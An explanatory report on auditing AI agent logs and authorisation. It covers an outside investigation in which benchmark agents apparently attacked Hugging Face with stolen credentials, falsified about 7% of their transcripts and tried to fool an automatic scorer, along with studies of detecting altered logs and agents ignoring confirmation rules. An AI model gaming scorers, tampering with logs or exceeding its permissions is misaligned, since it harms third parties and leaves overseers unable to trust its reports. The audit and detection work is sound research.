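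By then the investigators had written two drafts. In early August they had asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling the data would take too long. After seeing the 30% figure, OpenAI collected more transcripts and invited the investigators back.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript that came from the two models within the relevant dates and mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, which brought the team's total to about 1,300 after allowing for overlap with the earlier ones. The team repeated its test on 100 new messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had written them, linked six to a likely agent and couldn't place one. The investigators concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of activity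 on the board. Sampling error alone would allow a figure between about 86% and 97%, but a separate estimate, based on how much activity the system had lost when agents' environments restarted, pointed to a similar figure.

The extra visit changed the findings as well as the numbers, because the investigators discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. A report published after the second visit would have missed this, even though the team had already run automated searches over all of the roughly 285 transcripts it had.

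The test started from messages on one board, so it would miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files on outside services, though the team's searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.

The copy of the board might also have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. In the transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. The investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, when deletion would have been easier. They think agents probably didn't change the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

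### Missing times and missing stretches

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those with the time and computing power it had available. The investigators looked for points where an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and used them to estimate when the actions in between took place.

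The team tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from the others. Across about 139,000 attempts, half the predictions were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the estimates are weakest where there are few of them. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the team's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

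That is accurate enough to chart activity over six days, but not to establish the order of events that happened close together. For example, the team couldn't be sure whether three agents had made a discovery before the agent that announced it to the others. The refund case would be just as difficult, because the employee's approval at 14:04 and the payment at 14:05 were only a minute apart.

Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the run. Some ended too early, and in others the agent's environment had restarted, which removed recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't remember sending some messages it had written. Those messages survived because they were on the board, outside the transcript.

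### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The investigators couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, classified behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues call the agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

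The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second opinion, another analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

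The examiners in the Hearsay benchmark made a related mistake when they treated an agent's own account as independent support. The consequences are more serious here, because Wijk and colleagues couldn't check many of the episodes against the full transcripts. They warn that they may have described the agents' deception too charitably and exaggerated the agents' skill and coordination.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The team found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk. The team could also have measured how often the analysis was wrong by including transcripts for which they already knew the answers, as Dai and colleagues did.

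Without such a measurement, figures that depend on classification have an unknown margin of error. The figure of 700 attackers came from one of 12 automated searches of the transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed several cases the team already knew about, so its count is probably too low. For three other searches, including one for agents evading security checks, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the output.

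The board itself clearly shows that agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the attack left traces at Hugging Face. Their motive for the attack is less certain. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, because many agents wrote this in their reasoning. An agent's private reasoning is better evidence than a report written for someone else, since the agent has less reason to mislead there, but it is still the agent's own account.

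Wijk and colleagues say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be in a simpler case that people could investigate by hand. They also point out that nobody could have examined this much material in six days without AI. The realistic alternative was a much smaller sample, which can miss things, as they found with the first 285 transcripts.

### Did the agents corrupt OpenAI's logs?

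Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to recognise. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but they acknowledge that a good enough one might leave no trace in the transcript.

In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs to hide cheating, but says that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This at first appears to contradict the outside team's finding.

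Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read something other than the transcripts that the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues doubt this, at least for graders, because they guess that a grader checking for cheating would have used the same transcripts. They also found that OpenAI hadn't set up any such grader for this benchmark. If so, OpenAI's statement about graders would be correct but not very reassuring, because there was no grader for falsified entries to mislead.

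OpenAI may instead have meant attempts to change stored entries. The outside team also saw none of these succeed before 13 July. On that reading, the stored transcripts stayed intact, but some entries were already inaccurate when the system wrote them. Or the two reports may cover different attempts, since OpenAI's statement comes from a passage about both training and the July tests.

OpenAI doesn't say in its report which of these it means. The outside team didn't see that report until it came out, but OpenAI had received a draft describing the falsified entries a week before publication. Its discussion of tampering still doesn't mention the 7% figure. OpenAI could settle this by naming the logs that its monitors read and comparing them with the 96 transcripts in which the team found falsified entries. Until it does, an auditor should treat the outside team's finding as the better supported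 of the two, because Wijk and colleagues explain which transcripts they searched, how they searched them and what they might have missed.

More reassuringly, both reports found that the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer and rarely tried to deceive people.

### What OpenAI could see in its own records

OpenAI had far more material than its visitors. Its report covers events from April to late July, including the intrusion into its own systems. The company reviewed the reasoning and outputs of millions of earlier runs to learn how the behaviour had developed. It found, for example, that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses during one of the training runs that produced the main model. No outsider could have established this, and none has published a check of it.

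In several of its conclusions, OpenAI says that it found no evidence of an event. For example, agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that any other task ran the substitute. How much that absence of evidence proves depends on whether the relevant logs would have recorded such an event and whether they were complete. OpenAI's report doesn't estimate how complete the logs were, which is a fair question because the agents had gained administrator access to parts of the system under investigation.

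In an update on its incident page, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and at Hugging Face. The technical report adds that CrowdStrike had been assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. It says that these advisers validated "key findings" but doesn't specify which ones, so a reader can't tell which parts of the account they checked. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the account because their agreement didn't cover verifying OpenAI's claims.

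OpenAI could not at first tell from its own records that its agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents, but according to its technical report, nothing at that point connected the activity with Hugging Face.

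On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after discovering the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in their own evidence. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing what they had.

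## How is a log checked against records the agent did not write?

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared separately kept evidence. Auditors do this systematically through reconciliation, which means matching two records entry by entry, in both directions, to find what each lacks. For an AI agent, one record is usually the harness log. The other comes from a second writer, a party or component that keeps its own record of the same actions and that neither the agent nor the harness controls. Without this second record, an auditor may still find a breach but can't rule out breaches missing from the harness log.

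### From clay tablets to computer networks

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces the idea to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, which were clay tablets on which named witnesses put their own seals. Financial auditors use a modern version called third-party confirmation, in which they ask a company's bank what it holds for the company, or its customers what they owe, and compare the answers with the company's books. The replies should go straight to the auditor, because the company could alter any that it handled. Zhao uses this practice as the model for testing whether an agent's log is complete.

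*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applied the idea to networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. To check a computer, another requests its log, runs the logged inputs through a correct copy of the software, and compares the results with the logged outputs. This works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, which language models generally don't. Auditors of agents can therefore keep separate records, as PeerReview does, but usually can't check a log by replaying it.

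### Matching a month of emails

Suppose the shop's agent also answers customers by email. The harness log for April lists 1,000 emails. The shop's mail gateway, the server that all its outgoing email should pass through, lists 1,012 from the agent's account. The totals differ by only 12, but matching the entries one by one reveals 42 discrepancies, with 15 emails only in the log and 27 only at the gateway. The other 985 emails appear in both.

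Before matching any entries, the auditor has to define the period, the accounts and what counts as one action. An email to three people might produce one entry in the harness log and three at the gateway, so a careless count would show two emails missing from the log.

The auditor next chooses a matching key, the information that identifies the same action in both records. Ideally, this is a correlation identifier. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of the agent software OpenClaw, notes that OpenClaw's log entries for the start and end of each tool call include identifiers for the run and the call, which investigators can use to match sources. If the gateway never receives such an identifier, the auditor has to use the recipient, time and attachment hash instead, which is riskier. If the agent sent a customer the same email twice in a minute and the log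 omitted one, a careless match could pair the one log entry with both deliveries. Each entry should therefore count towards only one match.

Clock differences matter most when times are part of the key. The auditor can measure the difference from pairs that are certain to match. If the gateway's times are usually two minutes behind the harness's, the auditor corrects for that and allows a little variation. Allowing too much variation pairs unrelated emails and hides missing ones, while allowing too little leaves genuine pairs unmatched. Even with good identifiers, the auditor needs records from the last hours of March and the first hours of May, because an email can fall into different months in the two records.

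The auditor then traces log entries to the gateway's records to test occurrence (whether the logged actions happened), and traces the gateway's records to the log to test completeness (whether any actions are missing from it). When a log entry and a gateway record share an identifier, the auditor also compares the recipient and attachment, because an entry can have the right identifier but the wrong address.

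The 15 emails found only in the log may have an innocent explanation. The harness could have logged them before the gateway rejected them, or the gateway could have lost some of its entries. More seriously, the emails may have bypassed the gateway or never existed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported pushing its changes to a remote repository when its session log contained no push. If a harness logs such reports as completed actions, those entries will have no match in other records.

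The 27 found only at the gateway could be automatic retries, or emails that an employee sent from the agent's account. But the harness may also be failing to log some emails, the agent may be sending them through a script of its own, or someone may have deleted entries from the log. Suppose the investigation produces these results:

| Explanation | Only in the log | Only at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
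| Same emails, but one record cut the identifier short | 3 | 3 |
| Harness and gateway logged the email on different sides of midnight at the start or end of April | 4 | 5 |
| Gateway rejected the message after the harness had logged it as sent | 5 | 0 |
| Gateway delivered an automatic retry | 0 | 8 |
| Employee used the agent's account | 0 | 7 |
| Unexplained | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 27 |

The audit report should include some mismatches even after they have been explained. The five rejected emails have an innocent cause, but the log wrongly shows that customers received them. The log correctly omits the seven emails an employee sent, but the shop should stop sharing the account.

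The seven unexplained entries make up less than 1% of the emails, but they aren't a random sample, because if someone had tried to hide four emails, those emails would be among them. The auditor should report the entries as unexplained and not loosen the matching rules to make them match.

Software can do most of the matching. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording an agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes in logs that the agent can read but not alter. A program then compares these logs with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. The proposal treats unmatched entries as signs of hidden or fabricated actions, but most of those in the April example reflect neither. Even with a score of 0.99, the unmatched entries could include the one email that matters, so an auditor needs a list of them as well as the score.

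### Who can be the second writer?

An ordinary firm already has several candidates, though each covers only part of what an agent does.

| Second writer | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Recipient, time and attachments of each email that passed through it | Who used a shared account; email sent another way |
| Database | Which account read or changed which data, if the firm has switched on that logging | What the agent did with the data afterwards |
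| Bank | Money that entered or left an account | Whether anyone approved the payment; refunds as store credit |
| Cloud provider | Requests to create, change or delete rented servers and storage | Most of what a program does inside a server |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what the model replied | Whether the harness carried out the tool calls the model proposed |

These records are more useful together. For the €180 refund, the model provider can show that the model proposed the payment and the bank can show that it happened.

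For agents that run code, software in the operating system's kernel, or core, can keep another record of what their scripts do. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that the application's log may omit this activity. However, *AgentSight* (2025) notes that tools at this level lack the context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. A kernel record might show that a program deleted 400 files but not that a user had asked for a clean-up, so the auditor still needs the harness log to interpret it.

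Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt for it. In the refund case, the payment service would sign the time, the result, and hashes of the request and response. It would then encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log. The agent and its operator would never hold the signing key. In many existing designs, receipts are instead signed by a proxy, a program in the operator's infrastructure that relays the agent's traffic. Figuera objects that an operator who controls the proxy can also control what it signs.

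The proposal's main practical weakness, which Figuera acknowledges, is that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Receipts also can't reveal actions that never reach a participating service.

### How well does reconciliation catch false records?

Dai and colleagues tested a separate ledger, kept outside the harness, on the coding runs from their Hearsay benchmark. Any harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they recorded activity at both points. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and another recorder logged every program started and every file changed. A small program also copied the harness's own record as the harness wrote it, so that any later edit would show.

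They then compared the two accounts in both directions. The first check, which they call the query, finds omissions by looking for items in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record. The reverse check finds invented or altered text by looking for items in the record that never reached the ledger. Both checks compare text mechanically, without a model's judgement. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the record into items, plus a short list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add.

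| Test | Altered records found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| First runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out records from DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
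| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row is closer to a real audit than the first, because an auditor has only one version of each record and must use rules written for other records. The checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changes and 38 of 43 inventions. Readers who had only the harness's record did far worse. Claude, one of those readers, noticed about half of such alterations.

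However, the reverse check wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean held-out records (32%) when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because a harness stores the output of its last tool call but never sends it to the model, so that output has no match in the model traffic. The researchers had anticipated this for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the records. With every exemption applied, only one clean record remained flagged, but that result is too optimistic because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing which alarms they needed to remove.

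The researchers dealt with this by fixing all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs. The reverse check then flagged none of the 84 clean records. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatches, since the check flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with ledgers from different tasks. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero, because a rate of 3.5% would produce no alarms in 84 records about one time in 20.

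The query did report missing items in 15 of those 84 clean records. These reports were correct, because SWE-agent had failed to save the tool calls in question.

Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own checks. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable invention to each of 100 records. The checks caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because the reverse check tested only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version allowed each ledger item to match only once, like the rule for duplicate emails. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original check flagged none.

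Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it, so the researchers checked it against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. The copies matched the ledger byte for byte and led to the same findings. Such copies may not always be available. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, although all of those matched. The researchers also retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, whereas an auditor who arrives months later can retrieve them only if the provider has kept them that long.

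### When the harness also misleads the model

Comparing a harness's log with a record of model traffic can't reveal false information that the harness also gave the model. Dai and colleagues created this case by altering a harness to change failing test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. In the 11 of 14 runs that had a failing result to change, the model traffic in the ledger contained the same false pass as the harness's log, so the two agreed.

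When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, which shows whether it succeeded. In the other half of the ledger, the recorder on the computer had logged the test's real exit code, which exposed the deception by contradicting the false pass in all 11 runs. The same check raised no alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

In most of these runs the agent fixed the software fault anyway, but in two it didn't. Claude correctly reported both faults as unfixed when it had only the harness's record, but reported both as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to show a pattern, but they illustrate the danger of treating a second copy of a false statement as independent support.

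Exit codes also contain less information than full outputs. The checks missed two alterations in the 84-run test, one of which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output. That text never went to the model, and the recorder on the computer logged only the exit code. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes under one operator, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent that handles refunds for months.

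### What makes a second record trustworthy?

An operator that wants a second record, written by something outside the agent software, will probably have to set it up itself. Dai and colleagues ranked 16 agent frameworks on a five-step scale. Fourteen were on the lowest step because they either kept no lasting record of a session or could rewrite or delete that record in normal use. The other two, on the second step, kept a record that the software only added to. None reached the third step, which requires a second record written from outside the software and a comparison of the two. The study covered only frameworks with public source code, so it excluded products such as Claude Code. It also doesn't show how many firms have added a second record themselves.

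A second record can show that a log is complete only if every relevant action passes through the point where the second record is made. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a compromised agent that schedules a malicious program to run every hour. The computer's own scheduler runs the program long after the agent has stopped, so a recorder that follows only the agent's processes misses it. An auditor should test whether such methods bypass the recorder. In the 84-run test, the harness ran in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection bypassed the proxy.

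Closing other routes can disrupt the agent. When Dai and colleagues repeated their aider tests in isolation, the harness could no longer download a list of model settings and assumed a much lower limit on the length of replies. Seven runs ended after a single model call. They set these runs aside, supplied the correct limit and started again. A firm that isolates a working agent may well discover similar undocumented connections.

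The people who run the agent also shouldn't administer the second record. In the researchers' early runs, the harness had access to the ledger's database login and could have added entries. None of the five harnesses did, but the researchers gave the two recorders separate database accounts for the later runs. The database's owner could still remove the protections, so the provider's copies were valuable. How separate the administrators must be depends on who is checking the log, since a customer who distrusts the whole organisation would need a record from outside it.

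The second record should also predate the dispute. A list that the IT team compiles after a complaint is weaker evidence than entries the gateway wrote when it sent the emails. The auditor should obtain the original entries directly from whoever keeps them and check that nobody could have edited them since. Figuera's design addresses a similar risk. Someone who steals a service's signing key could backdate a false receipt, so the design relies on the time when the public log accepted the receipt.

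### Two records can be wrong together

Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Every computer that receives the report will log it accurately, so matching logs are not evidence of how strong the wind was. Detecting the error requires a different kind of evidence, such as a reading from another station nearby or a satellite image. The exit code provided such evidence when the harness gave the model misleading information.

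Two records can also miss the same action. In the April example, suppose that all the leftovers were genuine emails that one record had missed. The log missed 27 of the gateway's emails for every 985 it included. If the same ratio applied to the 15 emails the gateway missed, about 0.4 emails (15 × 27 ÷ 985) would be missing from both records. This estimate is reassuring only if the two records miss emails for unrelated reasons. If the agent used its own script to send emails from a private webmail account, neither the log nor the gateway would show any of them.

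Collusion has a similar effect, because a second writer can agree to omit an entry. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that their system can't expose misconduct that only an accomplice sees, and Figuera's protocol assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. A listener's notes on the *PeerReview* (2007) conference talk describe a partial solution, in which a fixed calculation selects the checkers, making it harder for a dishonest participant to choose a friendly one. A shop can't use a calculation to assign its bank, but a bank has little reason to falsify its ledger over a €180 refund. Collusion is more plausible between colleagues, or when one administrator controls both records.

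### Storage, staff time and privacy

Keeping the second record took fairly little storage and time in the coding tests. The essential data took up 1.08 times as much space as the harness's records, and nearly all of it was a copy of those records. Total storage was 2.78 times the size of the harness's records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy typically added about one millisecond to a model call.

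The overhead of checking grows faster when many parties check one another. In PeerReview, message traffic grows with the square of the number of computers if the system must eventually detect every fault, which limits it to hundreds of computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault makes much larger networks practical. For an ordinary firm, the main expense is more likely to be the time staff spend investigating records that have no match. Good identifiers reduce that time because fewer records that belong together go unmatched.

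Personal data can also leak from the second record. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that such logs can retain sensitive content, or identifiers that link a person's activities, and calls for access controls, data minimisation and limits on retention. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. To reconcile the April emails, the auditor needs the identifier, time, recipient and attachment hash, but not the message text.

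Replacing a value with its hash may not keep the value secret. Someone who knows that a hash represents a refund of up to €500 can hash all 50,000 possible amounts and find the match. Figuera's receipts prevent this by encrypting the hashes as well. But the unencrypted part of each receipt identifies the service's key and contains a code derived from the agent's access token. Anyone who reads the public log could therefore count the receipts a service issued for the same token without decrypting them.

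Short retention reduces these risks, but an auditor can reconcile two records only if both still exist. If the shop keeps its harness log for six months and its gateway log for 30 days, an auditor who arrives in July can read the agent's account of April but has no gateway log to compare it with.

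## How is it established that an action was authorised?

Matching the harness log with the bank's list can show that a refund took place, but not that anyone had permitted it. A log may record permission in a single field, such as "approved: yes". That field hides four separate questions:

- Who acted?
- On whose behalf?
- Under what permission?
- Did the permission cover this action, with these arguments, at this time?

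Arguments are the values that fill in a tool call, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a refund. In the coffee machine case, the refund agent acted on behalf of the employee who approved the refund. Its grant allowed €180 on one order and expired after ten minutes. A record reading "Approved: yes" would look the same if the employee had approved €18, or if the grant had expired an hour before the payment.

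The first question is about authentication, which establishes who is making a request. The last two are about authorisation, which decides whether to allow it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack permission for a specific request. Agents also make the second question harder, because the user who set the task, the model that chose the action and the software that holds the password may all be separate.

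### How a grant works

Most systems that issue grants use OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password. The September 2026 IETF draft on identity management for AI agents, which Zhao cites, builds on OAuth. The fullest description of this approach is in a July draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). An IETF working group adopted that text and replaced it with the September draft, which is still work in progress and not binding.

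A person signs in at the authorisation server, sees what access the agent has requested, and approves it. The agent then proves its own identity to the server and receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. The token identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the service it may use. It also has a scope, which sets out what the agent may do, and usually an expiry time. The service checks the token before it acts.

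Revocation means cancelling a permission before it expires. It takes effect only when the service relying on that permission receives the update, so a payment service that stored yesterday's decision might keep making payments. To judge a payment made around the time of a revocation, an auditor needs to know when the authorisation server revoked the permission and when the payment service received the update. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem because they soon expire even if the update never arrives.

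Agents can obtain tokens on their own behalf, with no user involved, so a valid token doesn't always mean that a person approved anything. Zhao's policy P-7 excludes such tokens. A valid token may also permit an action without limiting its arguments. For example, a scope of "may issue refunds" allows a refund of €18 or €18,000. Kasselman and colleagues describe a narrower kind, the transaction token, which can include the amount and is useless if altered.

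### Why a click is not a grant

Many agents pause during a task and ask the user to confirm the next step. The draft doesn't treat this confirmation as authorisation by itself, and requires the agent to tie it to a grant from the authorisation server. According to Zhao, the September version has the same rule. The press email of 6 March had a confirmation but no grant.

The agent's own software writes the confirmation, so a faulty harness could log a click that nobody made, or show the user one amount and send another. With a grant, the server checks who the person is and keeps its own record. For example, the agent could ask the server to send a request to the manager's phone, where she approves or refuses it. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this fits poorly with approvals in the middle of a task. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an individual submission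 to the IETF, would have the user confirm a specific proposal at the server, which would then issue the token.

The draft is weaker on what to record afterwards. Its minimum audit entry covers the agent, the user or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time, a correlation identifier, the risk assessment, and any later revocation.

The draft gives no reason for leaving out arguments such as an email's recipient, but two other passages suggest possible ones. It asks organisations to limit personal data in tokens, which would include a recipient's address. It also leaves policy to each organisation, and the policy determines which arguments matter. Neither reason justifies keeping no record of the arguments, since an organisation could store them separately or keep only a hash. An auditor can use the correlation identifier to look up in the mail gateway's log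 where the email went, but that log doesn't show which recipient the person approved.

### What if the record leaves out the amount?

Suppose the shop's policy requires an employee to approve the exact amount of every refund above €100. The authorisation server's log shows that an employee approved a refund on the coffee machine order, but it does not record an amount. The harness log and the bank's records both show a refund of €180.

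The employee may have approved €180, or she may have approved €18 and the harness then requested €180 and logged that figure as approved. All three records would be the same either way, but the shop followed its policy only if she approved €180. The auditor must therefore return "undecidable", by Zhao's Lemma 1.

Zhao generalises this as Corollary 2. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action, including the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records don't show such an approval for at least one action, no sound rule can return "supported". This holds whether the independent record omits a value or only the audited party recorded the approval.

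Whether the server's log is enough evidence of authorisation depends on what the shop promised in its policy. If the shop promised only that an employee would approve each refund, whatever the amount, the log could be enough. But customers who read "a person approves every large refund" probably assume that the person saw the amount.

### A purchase through two agents

Authorisation is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. On Monday, for example, a shop manager authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to €2,000 in total on office furniture by Friday. On Wednesday the agent picks eight chairs for €1,840 and passes the order to a payment agent that serves the whole company. The payment agent pays the supplier through an account it shares with three other agents and two bookkeepers.

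| Step | What the record must hold | How attribution is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manager authorises the purchasing agent | Manager, agent, type of goods, €2,000 limit, expiry and time of approval | The limit is only in the agent's written instructions, and the grant just allows it to place orders |
| Purchasing agent passes on the order | Both agents, the manager's grant, the supplier and the €1,840 | The payment agent receives a plain message and treats it as a user's request |
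| Payment agent pays | Payment agent, grant, order number, supplier and amount | The payment service and the bank record only the shared account |

In the first step, the limit has to be in the grant because an agent may ignore its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting emails from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. If the purchasing agent ignored a limit written only in its instructions and ordered €5,000 of furniture, the server's log would still show a valid grant for the order.

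When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's decision can look like a person's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in its coding agent, Claude Code. The second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so the task appears fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

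The payment agent may also have more authority than the manager delegated. If it can pay any invoice up to €10,000, the purchasing agent could ask it to pay for €4,000 of furniture, and it would. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because the payment agent uses its own authority to carry out a request the purchasing agent had no right to make. One remedy is for the purchasing agent to exchange its token for a narrower one that covers only a single payment of €1,840 to this supplier.

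Even then, the log might not show the whole chain. The IETF draft's minimum entry has fields for only one agent and one person or system it acts for. An entry for the payment could name the payment agent and the manager but leave out the purchasing agent, which chose the chairs. The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the full chain, but it doesn't add the fields needed for this to the minimum entry. Zhao leaves responsibility across such chains to future work.

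At the third step, the bank can prove that €1,840 went to the supplier, but any of the four agents or two bookkeepers could have sent it. The simplest fix is to give each agent its own account. If that isn't possible, the payment service can log the order number and a hash of the token with each payment. The auditor can then trace the payment to the manager's grant, and nobody who reads the log can reuse the token.

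The limit causes a further problem if the purchasing agent also orders a desk for €900 on Thursday. Each order is below €2,000, but together they come to €2,740. A service that checks payments one at a time would allow both, so a component outside the agents has to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

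Companies often guard against improper payments through separation of duties, where one person approves a payment and another makes it. Using two agents did not separate the duties here, because the payment agent only carried out the purchasing agent's request. An auditor can test for separation by checking whether any one person or agent could both trigger a payment and write the record of its approval. The chair purchase passes this test if the manager approved it at the authorisation server and can't edit the server's log.

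### Does an approval show that anyone checked?

A complete grant still doesn't show what the manager understood when she approved it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao observes that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of that understanding or awareness.

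Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. In the other 910 sessions, an ordinary approval log would have recorded that a person had reviewed and allowed the command.

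The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but the group that reached 50 prompts may also have included more of the testers who click quickly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic published the figures to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, real reviewers would have to be several times as careful as these testers for an approval click to be good evidence that someone had checked the command.

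Reviewers of finished code also seem to approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

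Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality. A clearer lesson for auditors is that a longer wait for review is weak evidence of greater care. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a change spent in a queue as well as any time someone spent reading it.

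Even careful reviewers sometimes can't make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reported incidents in which agents mishandled files. For example, a prompt might show a command that runs a script, but not what the script does. An experiment on approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a "conventional" screen that doesn't show the action's arguments. Someone who approves a payment on such a screen hasn't approved the amount, even if the server later adds it to the grant. The auditor therefore needs a copy of what the reviewer saw.

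In other cases nobody reviewed the action. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. If a company truthfully told customers in July that a person approved every command, that change could have made the statement false by September. An approval log should therefore show whether a person, a standing rule or a model made each decision.

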